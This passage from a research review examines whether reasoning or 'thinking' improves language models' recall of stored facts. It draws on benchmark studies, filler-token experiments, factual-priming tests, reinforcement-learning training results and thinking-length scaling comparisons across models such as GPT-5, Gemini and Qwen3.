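Zhao and colleagues compared thinking off and on in six models, on a sample of 800 SimpleQA questions. "On" meant low effort for the GPT-5 models, the smallest budget tested for Gemini and Claude, and thinking of natural length for Qwen3. Each cell gives the result with thinking off, then on. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Thinking tokens when on | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among attempted |
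|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 296 | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 534 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 469 | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% | 8% → 9% |
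| Qwen3-8B | 618 | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% | 5% → 10% |

GPT-5 more than doubled its accuracy with fewer than 500 thinking tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.9 points, and the two Qwen3 models declined slightly, by four or five questions out of 800, which is too few to mean much. Thinking also made the Qwen3 models more cautious, and Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell by more than half.

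All six models scored higher on FRAMES, where better reasoning also helps in answering the multi-fact questions. GPT-5 gained 50 points, and even the Qwen3 models gained 9 or 10.

Li compared 30 pairs of model versions, with and without thinking, on the questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Thinking raised the score in 18 pairs, and the average change over all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, at 17.3 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 gained 14.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11.0. The gains were largest in the middle tiers, 3 and 4, and there was no gain in tier 7, the most obscure.

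In that study a tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 points, so the average gain from thinking is worth as much as making the model

10^(2.3 / 15.9) ≈ 1.4 times larger.

By the same calculation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's gain matches the effect of making the model twelve times larger, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss matches the effect of shrinking it to a fifth of its size. These comparisons apply only to scores, and individual models differ greatly from the average.

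### Why the gains differ so much

The three studies' results differ even for the same model. With thinking on, GPT-5 gained 21 points on SimpleQA, and the share of WikiProfile facts it knew rose by 22 points, but its score on Li's questions rose only from 75.8% to 76.5%. Several differences between the studies could contribute to this gap.

**Abstention.** Thinking can change how often a model answers as well as what it recalls. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 71% of the SimpleQA questions, up from 42%, but the share of its attempts that were correct barely changed. Much of its 10-point gain may come from answering questions it had previously declined. This may also explain much of Claude Sonnet 4's gain, but Zhao and colleagues also changed that model's prompt when thinking was on, telling it to use its whole thinking budget.

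The evidence of better recall is clearer for GPT-5 mini. Its prompt didn't invite it to abstain, and without thinking it attempted 97% of the questions, so it withheld few answers. With thinking, it attempted far fewer questions but got more right. Extra attempts alone also can't explain GPT-5's gain, since its attempts rose by only 12 points while its correct answers rose by 21.

WikiProfile largely avoids this problem. Its prompt asks only for the answer, and its score excludes refusals and other responses that the grader can't classify as right or wrong. These made up less than 5% of all responses. Li scores a refusal as zero, and the questions about computer scientists, which make up 43% of tiers 5 to 7, invite the model to say if it doesn't know the person. Li attributes the losses with thinking on, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, largely to more frequent refusals.

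Thinking can improve recall only for facts that a model has stored but can't produce directly. The model already recalls nearly all the answers to easy questions, and it has stored few of the answers to very obscure ones. This would explain why Li found the largest gains in the middle tiers of difficulty. Averaging over all seven tiers then makes the effect look small. For example, gains of 8 points in two tiers and none in the other five would average 2.3 points.

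Which facts are stored but can't be recalled directly depends on the model. Qwen3-8B got under 4% of SimpleQA questions right with or without thinking, and it probably never stored most of the answers. Small models get almost no tier 6 questions right, but thinking raised the tier 6 accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in Li's study at 1.6 trillion parameters, from 16.5% to 46.4%. It appears to have stored many of these facts without being able to recall them directly.

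GPT-5 and the newer Gemini models think by default, so researchers have to turn thinking off to measure what it adds. Zhao and colleagues set GPT-5 to "minimal" effort and measured an average of zero thinking tokens, so their comparison is sound on this point. Calderon and colleagues set the effort or budget to zero but don't report how many thinking tokens the models then used. If some thinking remained, their figures understate the gain from thinking.

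Li doesn't explain in the experimental setup how thinking was turned off in the "base" versions. If GPT-5's base version ran at its default setting, the 0.7-point difference compares two amounts of thinking rather than thinking with no thinking. The same could apply to other models in the 30 pairs that think by default, which would pull the average gain toward zero. The 2.3-point figure is therefore weak evidence that turning thinking on does little.

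Some of GPT-5's large gains from thinking may make up for a weak non-thinking mode, because a model trained to think before answering may do unusually badly when it can't. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 encoded almost the same share of facts, but without thinking GPT-4.1 directly recalled 66% and GPT-5 only 62%. GPT-5 moved ahead only with thinking on. A model with a stronger non-thinking mode would have less to gain from thinking.

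WikiProfile also covers comparatively prominent facts, all taken from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Even its "rare" facts are about subjects that have their own page. The finding that leading models encode 95–98% of facts therefore can't be extended to the much larger number of facts that few documents mention. In Li's tier 7, the best models answer only about 22–28% of the questions, and thinking brings no gain. Most of the tier 7 facts are probably missing from the weights or stored too weakly for thinking to recover. If the models had stored most of them and merely failed to recall them, thinking should have recovered at least some.

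## How a short stretch of thinking helps a model recall

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations for how thinking helps a model recall facts it has stored. The first is that generating text gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text contains. The second is that the text may also contain related facts that make the answer easier to produce.

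The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with thinking off and with it on. They used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a benchmark that fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" From EntityQuestions they kept only four templates, which ask for an author, a spouse, a music label or a manufacturer, because those answers are hard to guess and easy to grade.

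### More right answers in 100 attempts

Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. The gap often widened as k grew, and Qwen3-32B's pass@k on SimpleQA Verified nearly doubled. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking brings out answers "effectively unreachable" without it. In studies of mathematics and programming, by contrast, the training that produces reasoning models usually raises pass@k at small k but not at large k, which suggests that it mostly makes already available answers more likely.

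"Unreachable" here means rare, not impossible. If a model gives the right answer in 0.5% of its samples, 100 samples will all miss it 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰). The Qwen3-32B result is also confounded by different sampling settings. Following Qwen's recommendations, the researchers sampled from the most likely tokens that make up 95% of the probability when thinking was on, but only 80% when it was off. The narrower setting removes many unlikely answers, which lowers pass@k at large k. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with the same settings in both modes, so its gains don't have this confound.

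To summarize each pair of curves in one number, the researchers defined

Ω = Σ k · (on_k − off_k) / off_k ÷ Σ k,

where on_k and off_k are pass@k with thinking on and off, and both sums run from k = 1 to 100. Ω is thus the average relative gain, with more weight on larger k. Values of k above 50 carry three quarters of the weight, while pass@1, the accuracy a user sees, carries 1 part in 5,050. Ω was higher for the less capable models, which suggests that stronger models need less help to recall what they have stored.

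Thinking improves recall even on simple questions, so it does more than divide a problem into steps. If that were all it did, multi-step questions should gain the most. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified need only one step. Gekhman and colleagues compared the simple questions with those that the benchmark labels as multi-step or as requiring reasoning, and found no sign that the complex ones gained more. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the confidence interval for the gain on complex questions included zero, though the benchmark has too few of these questions for a precise comparison.

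### Computation without content

To test the effect of computation alone, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

Meaningless text can help because a model does a fixed amount of work at each token position. A model with 60 layers performs 60 rounds of processing per position, so each filler token adds 60 more. In those rounds, the model can attend to the question again, search its weights for related information and store partial results to use in the answer.

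Filler lets the model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. Because the filler words are fixed in advance, the last layer's output never feeds back into the first layer. In real thinking, the model turns the last layer's output into a word and reads that word at the next position, so it can build on a result for another 60 rounds of computation.

The researchers compared long filler with a single "Let me think," both in thinking mode, to check whether the gain from filler came only from the model being trained more with thinking on than off. The long filler consistently did better, and only the amount of text differed. The 5.6-point gain from long filler on SimpleQA Verified is measured against thinking turned off, so it may still include some effect of the mode.

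One question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it restated the question, planned a web search it couldn't run, and gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered 2018 after the long filler, but not after the single phrase. The model could have guessed the right year by luck, so this example illustrates the effect but doesn't prove it.

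In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens inside a model as it processes filler. They asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and placed dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. With 100 to 500 of these, accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. The answer position attended less to the question and more to the filler, which in turn attended to the question.

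They then paired questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the model's internal state at the filler positions from the first question to the second. With 100 dots as filler, the model answered the second question with the first question's answer 13% of the time. Filler positions can therefore hold a fact the model has retrieved.

These experiments are weaker evidence about whether filler makes retrieval succeed. When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two facts, both facts were often readable at the filler positions and only the sum was missing. With filler, its accuracy rose even more on systems of equations, which require no recall, from 31% to 61%. Much of the benefit in these tasks may therefore come from better arithmetic. Gekhman and colleagues' questions are better evidence about recall because most of them require no calculation.

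The type and position of the filler matter too. In Brauer and colleagues' test, scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse than ordered ones, and filler placed before the question didn't help. At each position, a model can use only the tokens up to that point, so it can't process the question during filler that comes before it. This may explain why, in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), putting 30 unrelated tokens before a request didn't change which wordings retrieved a fact.

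Early studies found that filler helped only models trained to use it. Newer models can benefit without such training, though not every model does on every task. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains in question answering and mathematics, with larger gains for smaller models. More filler helps only up to a point, and in Gekhman and colleagues' tests no length of filler fully matched real thinking.

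### Related facts

When Gemini 2.5 Flash thinks about a simple factual question, it tends to list candidate answers, describe searches it would run and recall facts about the subject, and it rarely derives anything. Gekhman and colleagues propose that the recalled facts make the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming.

They tested this in three steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts from each stretch of thinking. Other prompts then removed facts that only restated the question, and any statement that gave the correct answer or the model's own answer as the answer to the question. Finally, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered again with the remaining list, which was either added as extra context with thinking off or used in place of its thinking with thinking on.

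A list of facts also adds tokens, so the researchers compared each version with filler of similar length. The filler was "There is no factual information in the context" with thinking off and "Let me think" with thinking on. The facts produced considerably higher pass@k than the filler in both modes. On EntityQuestions, a list of facts did as well as the full thinking it replaced and used far less text.

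Their main example asks for the tenth king of Nepal:

- Without thinking, the model answered Jitari Malla, which is wrong.
- With thinking, it listed ten kings in order and gave the right answer, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev.
- With thinking off and the list as context, minus the entry that named the tenth king, it again answered correctly.
- With filler of the same length as the list, it named the seventh king, Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah.

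In their summary for Google's research blog, Gekhman and colleagues call the first nine kings a "semantic warm-up" for the tenth. A more specific explanation is that few texts call Birendra "the tenth king", while many list him after his predecessor, so naming the ninth king makes the question resemble the training data. This fits *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, which reports that recall depended on how many of the final words of a training sentence reappeared just before the answer. Recall succeeded 2% of the time with one such word and 97% with four.

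The example is also unusually favorable, because the model can count through a list. A question about who someone married offers no such sequence.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, found a similar effect by changing only the prompt. They asked DeepSeek V3, a non-reasoning model, multiple-choice questions about medical codes. To identify code 57.95, the replacement of a urinary catheter, a model can first recall the chapter on urinary procedures and then the range from 57.0 to 57.99. DeepSeek V3 got 54% right when it answered directly, 63% when it could explain its answer freely, and 72% when the prompt told it to work through the hierarchy of codes. On PopQA, which asks about less popular subjects, the corresponding figures were 43%, 51% and 57%. Recalling relevant material helped more than explaining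 freely, although the researchers didn't match the lengths of the responses.

### Whether the answer leaks through

The test of related facts depends on removing the answer from the list of facts. Gekhman and colleagues' main filter removes a statement only if it links the answer to the question. If the model had considered five possible authors of a book, a fact about the correct author's other novels could stay on the list. The list would then narrow the choice to a few names, including the right one.

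The researchers checked for this with a stricter filter that removes every fact mentioning the answer. The stricter lists helped less than the original ones but still clearly more than filler, so only part of the measured effect comes from having the answer in the list. They report this check only with thinking off.

The facts come from the model's own thinking, so even the strict filter can't rule out that the model had already found the answer when it recalled them. If the model thought of Birendra early and then recalled events of his reign, those events could still identify him after his name was removed. The experiment shows that such facts help a model produce the answer when it reads them, but not that the model originally found the answer by recalling them.

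*From Storage to Access* (2026) argues that existing methods for activating stored knowledge can't cleanly separate the effect of activation from that of reasoning or retrieval. Its own design gives the model an incomplete set of retrieved facts that offers clues but no full path to the answer.

### How much each mechanism explains

The published accuracies for Gemini 2.5 Flash make a rough comparison possible:

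| | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Its own thinking, only samples that recall facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |

On these figures, filler produces 77% of the gain from real thinking on SimpleQA Verified and 87% on EntityQuestions. The last two rows leave out 25 and 39 questions, respectively, for which some type of thinking never occurred. Depending on how the model did on those questions, filler's share could be from 62% to 85% on SimpleQA Verified and from 75% to more than 100% on EntityQuestions.

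Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that related facts drive most of the benefit, because a short list of facts recovers most of the gain in pass@k for k up to 100. The two findings are compatible. A model may be able to reach the same stored fact through either more computation or a helpful clue, so the shares don't have to add up to 100%. The extra computation appears to provide most of the benefit when someone asks a question once, while the content of the thinking matters more for rare answers that appear only in many samples.

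The last row of the table also suggests that the content of the thinking has a modest effect on individual answers. For the same questions, thinking that included at least one fact led to the right answer 1.5 to 2.3 points more often than thinking in general. False facts in the thinking are associated with more wrong answers. The filler and fact-list experiments all used one model, so the relative effects of filler and facts could differ in other models.

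### Training a model to recall better

If some failures come from poor access to stored facts, training might improve that access without teaching the missing facts. Most of the studies that try this use reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In the version that Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used, each response's advantage is

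A_k = r_k − (average r in the group),

where r_k is its score. If one of eight responses is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right one has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one −0.125. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The score depends on the final answer, so the model is free to find whatever thinking works.

Ma and Hewitt first checked whether reasoning models already think as well as they can about factual questions. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by an average of 0.8 points across four models and two question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Four of the eight gains were statistically significant (GPT-5.2's on both sets and two other models' on TriviaQA), but the other four could be chance. Thinking itself clearly helped, since forcing three of the models to leave their thinking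 empty lowered their recall by 6.9 points on average.

The cue isn't specific to recall, since GPT-5.2 also gained 1.2 points from it on mathematics problems, though the other three models lost slightly.

Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on TriviaQA questions. To measure recall, they had another model extract a single answer from each response and checked whether that answer contained the reference answer. Recall rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. On SimpleQA it rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance.

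Exact matches on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that increase reflects better formatting because the training rewarded exact wording. Ma and Hewitt also do not describe checking whether the TriviaQA training and test questions share facts. The smaller gains on the other benchmarks are therefore stronger evidence of better recall.

The trained model didn't need to think much longer. Its average thinking length on TriviaQA rose from 94 tokens to 107, and its thinking didn't look consistently better. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned to the wrong answer, "Abdul Hamid", while the trained one gave Rudyard Kipling directly.

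Zhang and colleagues tested more strictly whether training improves access to facts it doesn't teach. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions it couldn't answer, about facts that seemed absent from a large body of web text. They then tested it on common facts that it had failed to recall in three attempts, using different kinds of relations from those in training. Recall of the common facts rose from 0% to 10.1%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the correct answers, raised it to only 0.96%. The researchers had to estimate which facts the model had seen, but the difference between the two methods doesn't depend on an exact estimate.

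In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a smaller gain by fine-tuning the base version of Qwen3-14B on thinking sampled from its reasoning version. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on TriviaQA was 74.9%, compared with 72.9% for the reasoning version. Most of the improvement came from the right answer appearing in the thinking more often. Accuracy rose most on questions of medium difficulty, and most hard questions stayed hard.

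### Better recall with no thinking at all

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) removed thinking from the training. Their models had to answer in a few words, and another model scored each answer as right or wrong. To make sure the models weren't simply learning the test answers, the researchers removed every test question they could identify that asked for the same fact as a training question. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

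| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% → 69.9% | 30.2% → 46.4% | 23.5% → 31.4% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9% → 65.9% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4% → 59.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% | 17.0% → 22.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The relative gain averaged about 27%. A 72-billion-parameter model improved by 15 points on Natural Questions, so the effect isn't limited to small models. Outside SimpleQA, training always beat both step-by-step prompting and a majority vote over 32 answers from the original model.

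The gains came mostly from answers the models could already produce occasionally. Yang and colleagues drew 128 samples per question before training. Among questions the original models got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those whose right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 samples, but only 6–13% of those whose right answer had never appeared. After training, one or two samples were often as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 had been before. With 256 samples, the difference between the original and trained models was small.

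The most useful training questions were those whose answers never appeared in the 128 samples. They made up only about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Training only on questions with intermediate success rates produced 70%, and training only on easy ones produced 31%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so they don't measure each group's share of the improvement.

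A model can learn from questions it never answered correctly in 128 samples, because the right answer may still have a small probability. An answer with a probability of 0.2% would be missing from all 128 samples 77% of the time. Training draws 40 samples per question, five in each of eight rounds, which gives that answer about an 8% chance of appearing at least once. When it appears, training makes it more likely. On SimpleQA, right answers were probably too rare for this to work, or the models hadn't stored the facts.

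The measured gains may be somewhat too high. The automatic grader accepted 45 of 100 answers from before training and 59 of 100 from after, while human graders accepted 56 and 64. The automatic grader never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 11 right ones from before training and only 5 from after. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer wording, though the sample is too small to determine how much.

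These results weaken the claim that recall needs thinking. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that a model may recall some stored facts only when it thinks. But that dependence partly results from how developers trained the model, and further training can let it recall some facts of this kind immediately. It is uncertain how far this applies to reasoning models, because Yang and colleagues trained only models that normally answer without thinking, and compared them with step-by-step prompting rather than with trained reasoning. After its training, Ma and Hewitt's model still gained 0.6 points on TriviaQA from the "think step-by-step" cue, so additional thinking still helped slightly.

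## What happens to accuracy as thinking gets longer

Low-effort thinking roughly doubled GPT-5's accuracy on Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA questions, to 41%. At high effort the model thought for about ten times as long, but its accuracy rose by only about 2 points more. (The last figure is an estimate based on an F-score that stayed near 52% and a 9-point rise in wrong answers.)

In most other models, accuracy also rises a lot early on and only a little after that. Some gain nothing after the first few hundred tokens, while a few recent models keep gaining by amounts too large to be chance.

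### Fourteen models, three ways of thinking longer

Zhao and colleagues asked each of their 14 models the same questions at several thinking lengths. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES. Five OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open gpt-oss-20b) ran at low, medium and high effort, and xAI's Grok-3 mini ran at low and high. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 ran with varying token budgets. The other five, small open models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, ran with budget forcing.

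| Model and test | Increase in thinking | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, all three benchmarks | more than 8 times | almost none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | nearly 3 times | under 2 points |
| GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b on FRAMES, low to medium effort | one level | 3–5 points |
| The same two on FRAMES, medium to high effort | more than 2 times | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on SimpleQA, budget of 256 to 1,024 | 4 times the budget | over 6 points |
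| The same two on SimpleQA, budget of 1,024 to 2,048 | 2 times the budget | none |

The researchers count a model as improving only if its accuracy rises consistently, by more than 2 points between thinking levels. Most of the 14 models don't meet this standard, and the two Gemini models are the clearest exceptions. Even on FRAMES, where better reasoning also helps, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b stopped improving after medium effort.

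Two reruns support the main result. One used SimpleQA Verified, where Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the exception. The other dropped the prompt's invitation to say "I don't know", so changes in the models' caution were less likely to mask changes in recall. The accuracy of GPT-5 and o3-mini still barely changed with longer thinking, and Qwen3-8B's went up and down with no clear trend.

The five models with budget forcing add little to this evidence, because the method is crude and the two Qwen3 models probably had few stored answers to recall. Among the models with built-in effort levels, o4-mini has the most striking result. It had ample room to improve, but its accuracy barely rose when it used over eight times as many tokens.

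### Budgets too small to finish thinking

The Gemini 2.5 models gained accuracy with larger budgets because the smallest ones cut off their thinking. One SimpleQA question is how much Jeffrey Epstein's bond was at the Palm Beach County jail on July 27, 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking ended with a plan to pinpoint the amount, and the model answered that it didn't know. With 512 tokens, it finished thinking and gave a wrong amount.

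In that example, the model gave an answer with the larger budget, but it was wrong. Across all SimpleQA questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more right answers and more wrong ones as its budget grew, so some of its 6-point gain comes from questions it had declined with smaller budgets. But its F-score also rose by more than 5 points, which suggests the additional answers were worth having.

In the rerun without the invitation to abstain, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged only 190 to 350 thinking tokens, even with larger budgets. Its accuracy rose between 190 and 290 tokens and fell at 350. GPT-5 used more thinking tokens than this even at low effort. The Gemini results therefore cover the early, steep part of the curve and give little evidence about accuracy after thousands of tokens.

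A limit on total output can lower accuracy more than a thinking budget can, because a model that reaches it while still thinking never gives an answer. In *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, Inspect Evals' public implementation of the two benchmarks, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model got 10.8% of SimpleQA Verified right with a limit of 128,000 tokens and did worse with a limit of 2,048. Anyone who compares accuracy across token limits therefore needs to check whether the model could finish within the lowest one.

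### Many attempts instead of one long one

Zhao and colleagues also tried majority voting, with up to 15 answers per question from five models. o3-mini used over 15 times as many thinking tokens, and its accuracy didn't change. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained about 1 point on SimpleQA from the first five answers and nothing from the next ten. On FACTS Parametric, those two models and Qwen3-8B gained nothing.

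Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the exception, but it gained only 4 points on SimpleQA with 15 times the computation. A small token budget can't explain the gain this time, because each sample was allowed 1,024 tokens. Voting did reduce wrong answers from all five models, mainly because they abstained more often.

These results are consistent with the large gains in pass@k when a model has many attempts at a factual question, since pass@k requires only one attempt to be right. In a vote, the right answer has to be the most common one. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with one tempting wrong answer, and is right 55% of the time on the first and 45% on the second. Its average accuracy is 50%. With a vote over 15 samples, it gets the first question right about 65% of the time and the second about 35%, so it answers each question more consistently, but its average accuracy is still 50%.

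The flat results suggest that a model often repeats the same wrong answer across samples on factual questions, unlike in mathematics, or that right answers are too rare to win a vote among the samples.

OpenAI's "Pro" versions offer a similar comparison in commercial products. OpenAI describes the Pro version of GPT-5 as a setting of its GPT-5 thinking model that uses parallel computation, so the stored facts should be the same. On Li's questions in seven tiers of obscurity, the Pro versions outscored the standard ones by these amounts:

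- GPT-5: 1.2 points
- GPT-5.2: 0.8 points
- GPT-5.4: 5.5 points
- GPT-5.5: 0.9 points

One point on this test is about 13 questions, so each of the three small gains could be chance, though the fact that all three are positive is some evidence of a real effect. GPT-5's gain also depends on the baseline, since the Pro version is only 0.5 points better than GPT-5 with thinking turned on. Most of GPT-5.5's gain comes from tier 6, the second most obscure, where accuracy rose from 67.4% to 72.2%.

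Li doesn't draw conclusions from the 5.5-point gain for GPT-5.4 because the study's estimates of model size are imprecise. That imprecision makes the implied difference in size doubtful, but it doesn't explain the difference in scores. The gap is about 70 questions, which is too many for chance. The Pro version may refuse less often, or it may really recall more. The other three comparisons suggest that parallel computation doesn't usually produce such a gain.

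### Filler of increasing length

Long thinking could stop helping because its content gets worse, for example if the model repeats itself or builds on a mistake. Gekhman and colleagues removed that possibility by varying the length of the "Let me think." filler they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew, with small fluctuations, until the input reached 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

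So the benefit of extra computation also runs out when the text has no content that could mislead the model. The decline after 2,048 tokens is harder to interpret, because thousands of repetitions of one phrase are unlike the model's normal input or output and put a long stretch of useless text between the question and the answer. Ordinary thinking of the same length might not do the same harm.

The researchers measured the benefit with Ω, which gives most of its weight to large numbers of samples, so the benefit for a single answer could peak at a different length. The experiment used only one model, so 2,048 tokens isn't a general limit.

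### A contrary result on complex questions

Results are more favorable in *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas, 2025), which reports that extra computation and larger token budgets consistently raise factual accuracy by 2–8%.

They first collected the thinking of two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, on about 3,500 questions from ComplexWebQuestions, a benchmark of questions that each require several linked facts. They then fine-tuned six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to imitate that thinking. For a second set of fine-tuned models, which they call fs1, they gave the two reasoning models relevant facts from Wikidata, so that the thinking in the training data contained fewer errors. They tested all the models on six benchmarks with a total of 22,600 questions.

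Much of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues is only apparent. The gains from a single answer per question come from comparing a model trained to think at length with the same model before that training, which is closer to comparing thinking with no thinking than short thinking with long. The gains were clear only in the two smallest models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and they shrank from 3 billion parameters upward.

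The researchers also used budget forcing to vary the thinking length on 1,000 questions from ComplexWebQuestions. The accuracy of their 32-billion-parameter models rose as the limit went from 256 to 2,048 tokens, then stayed level up to 8,192. The thinking they had collected from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 1,400 tokens without the Wikidata facts and 930 with them. Limits of 256 or 512 tokens would therefore have cut off much of what their models had learned to write, as the smallest budgets did with Gemini 2.5. The researchers suggest that thinking beyond about 2,000 tokens is redundant for factual questions.

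The steadily rising curve comes from counting a question as solved if any of up to 16 sampled answers is right. With majority voting, accuracy peaked at two samples and then fell. Even that peak is misleading, because ties counted as correct. With two samples, one right answer and one wrong answer make a tie, so the vote succeeds whenever either answer is right. Ties become less common with more samples, which would make accuracy appear to fall even if voting did no harm.

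The published version, *Follow the Path* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas), also relies on sampling. It reports that fs1 training raises pass@k by 6 to 14 points over models without it. This supports the training method, but doesn't show that a given model benefits from thinking longer.

The type of question still affects how much longer thinking helps. A model that has to find a person's birthplace and then the mayor of that town needs enough thinking to get through both steps. Longer thinking should help more on such questions than on a question about a single date, and the FRAMES results for GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b agree with that. But in both studies, accuracy levels off once the model has had enough room to finish.

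### How small a gain these studies can detect

A benchmark score is an estimate, since another sample of questions would give a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this difference, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

for a model that gets a share p of n questions right. For an accuracy of 40% on 800 questions it is 1.7 percentage points.

Comparisons between effort levels are somewhat more precise because the model answers the same questions each time, so only questions that change between right and wrong affect the difference. If one question in ten changes, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.1/800), or 1.1 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 points each way. Zhao and colleagues' data therefore can't distinguish a flat curve from one that rises by a point or two, but they do rule out further gains as large as GPT-5's from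 no thinking to low effort.

Another limitation is that the tests cover few levels of thinking. GPT-5 has results for no thinking and for three effort levels, the lowest of which already uses hundreds of tokens, so the results don't show whether it reaches most of its gain after 100 tokens or only after 400. None of the tests reached 50,000 tokens, so a model that needed that many to find a fact would look the same as one that could never find it.

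All 14 models are also from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since released models with more effort levels and much longer thinking, and better training could have made that extra thinking more useful for recall.

### Newer models and a larger benchmark

Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis publish results for many models at several effort levels. Their benchmark, AA-Omniscience, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. At 40% accuracy, the standard error is 0.6 points, about a third of that in Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA tests. The table shows accuracy in early 2026. A dash means the list has no result for that level.

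| Model | Off or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 37.4% | 38.9% | 40.7% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.3% | – | 37.7% | – | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 18.2% | – | 22.2% | 24.0% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 47.1% | – | 55.9% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 15.7% | – | 21.5% | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | 14.2% | – | 15.5% | – |
| Amazon Nova 2.0 Pro | 16.1% | 22.1% | 22.0% | – | – |

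GPT-5 again made most of its gain at the first step, rising about 9 points from minimal to low effort and another 3 from low to high. The later gain is well beyond chance with 6,000 questions, but could easily have gone unnoticed with 800. GPT-5's accuracy therefore kept rising with more effort, but more slowly. Nova 2.0 Pro is the only model in the table whose accuracy didn't rise between its thinking levels.

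Three models gained much more. Accuracy rose by about 9 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 6 for gpt-oss-120b from low to high effort, and by 6 for GPT-5.2 from medium to xhigh. These results are the best evidence against the claim that longer thinking barely helps recall, and they have several possible explanations.

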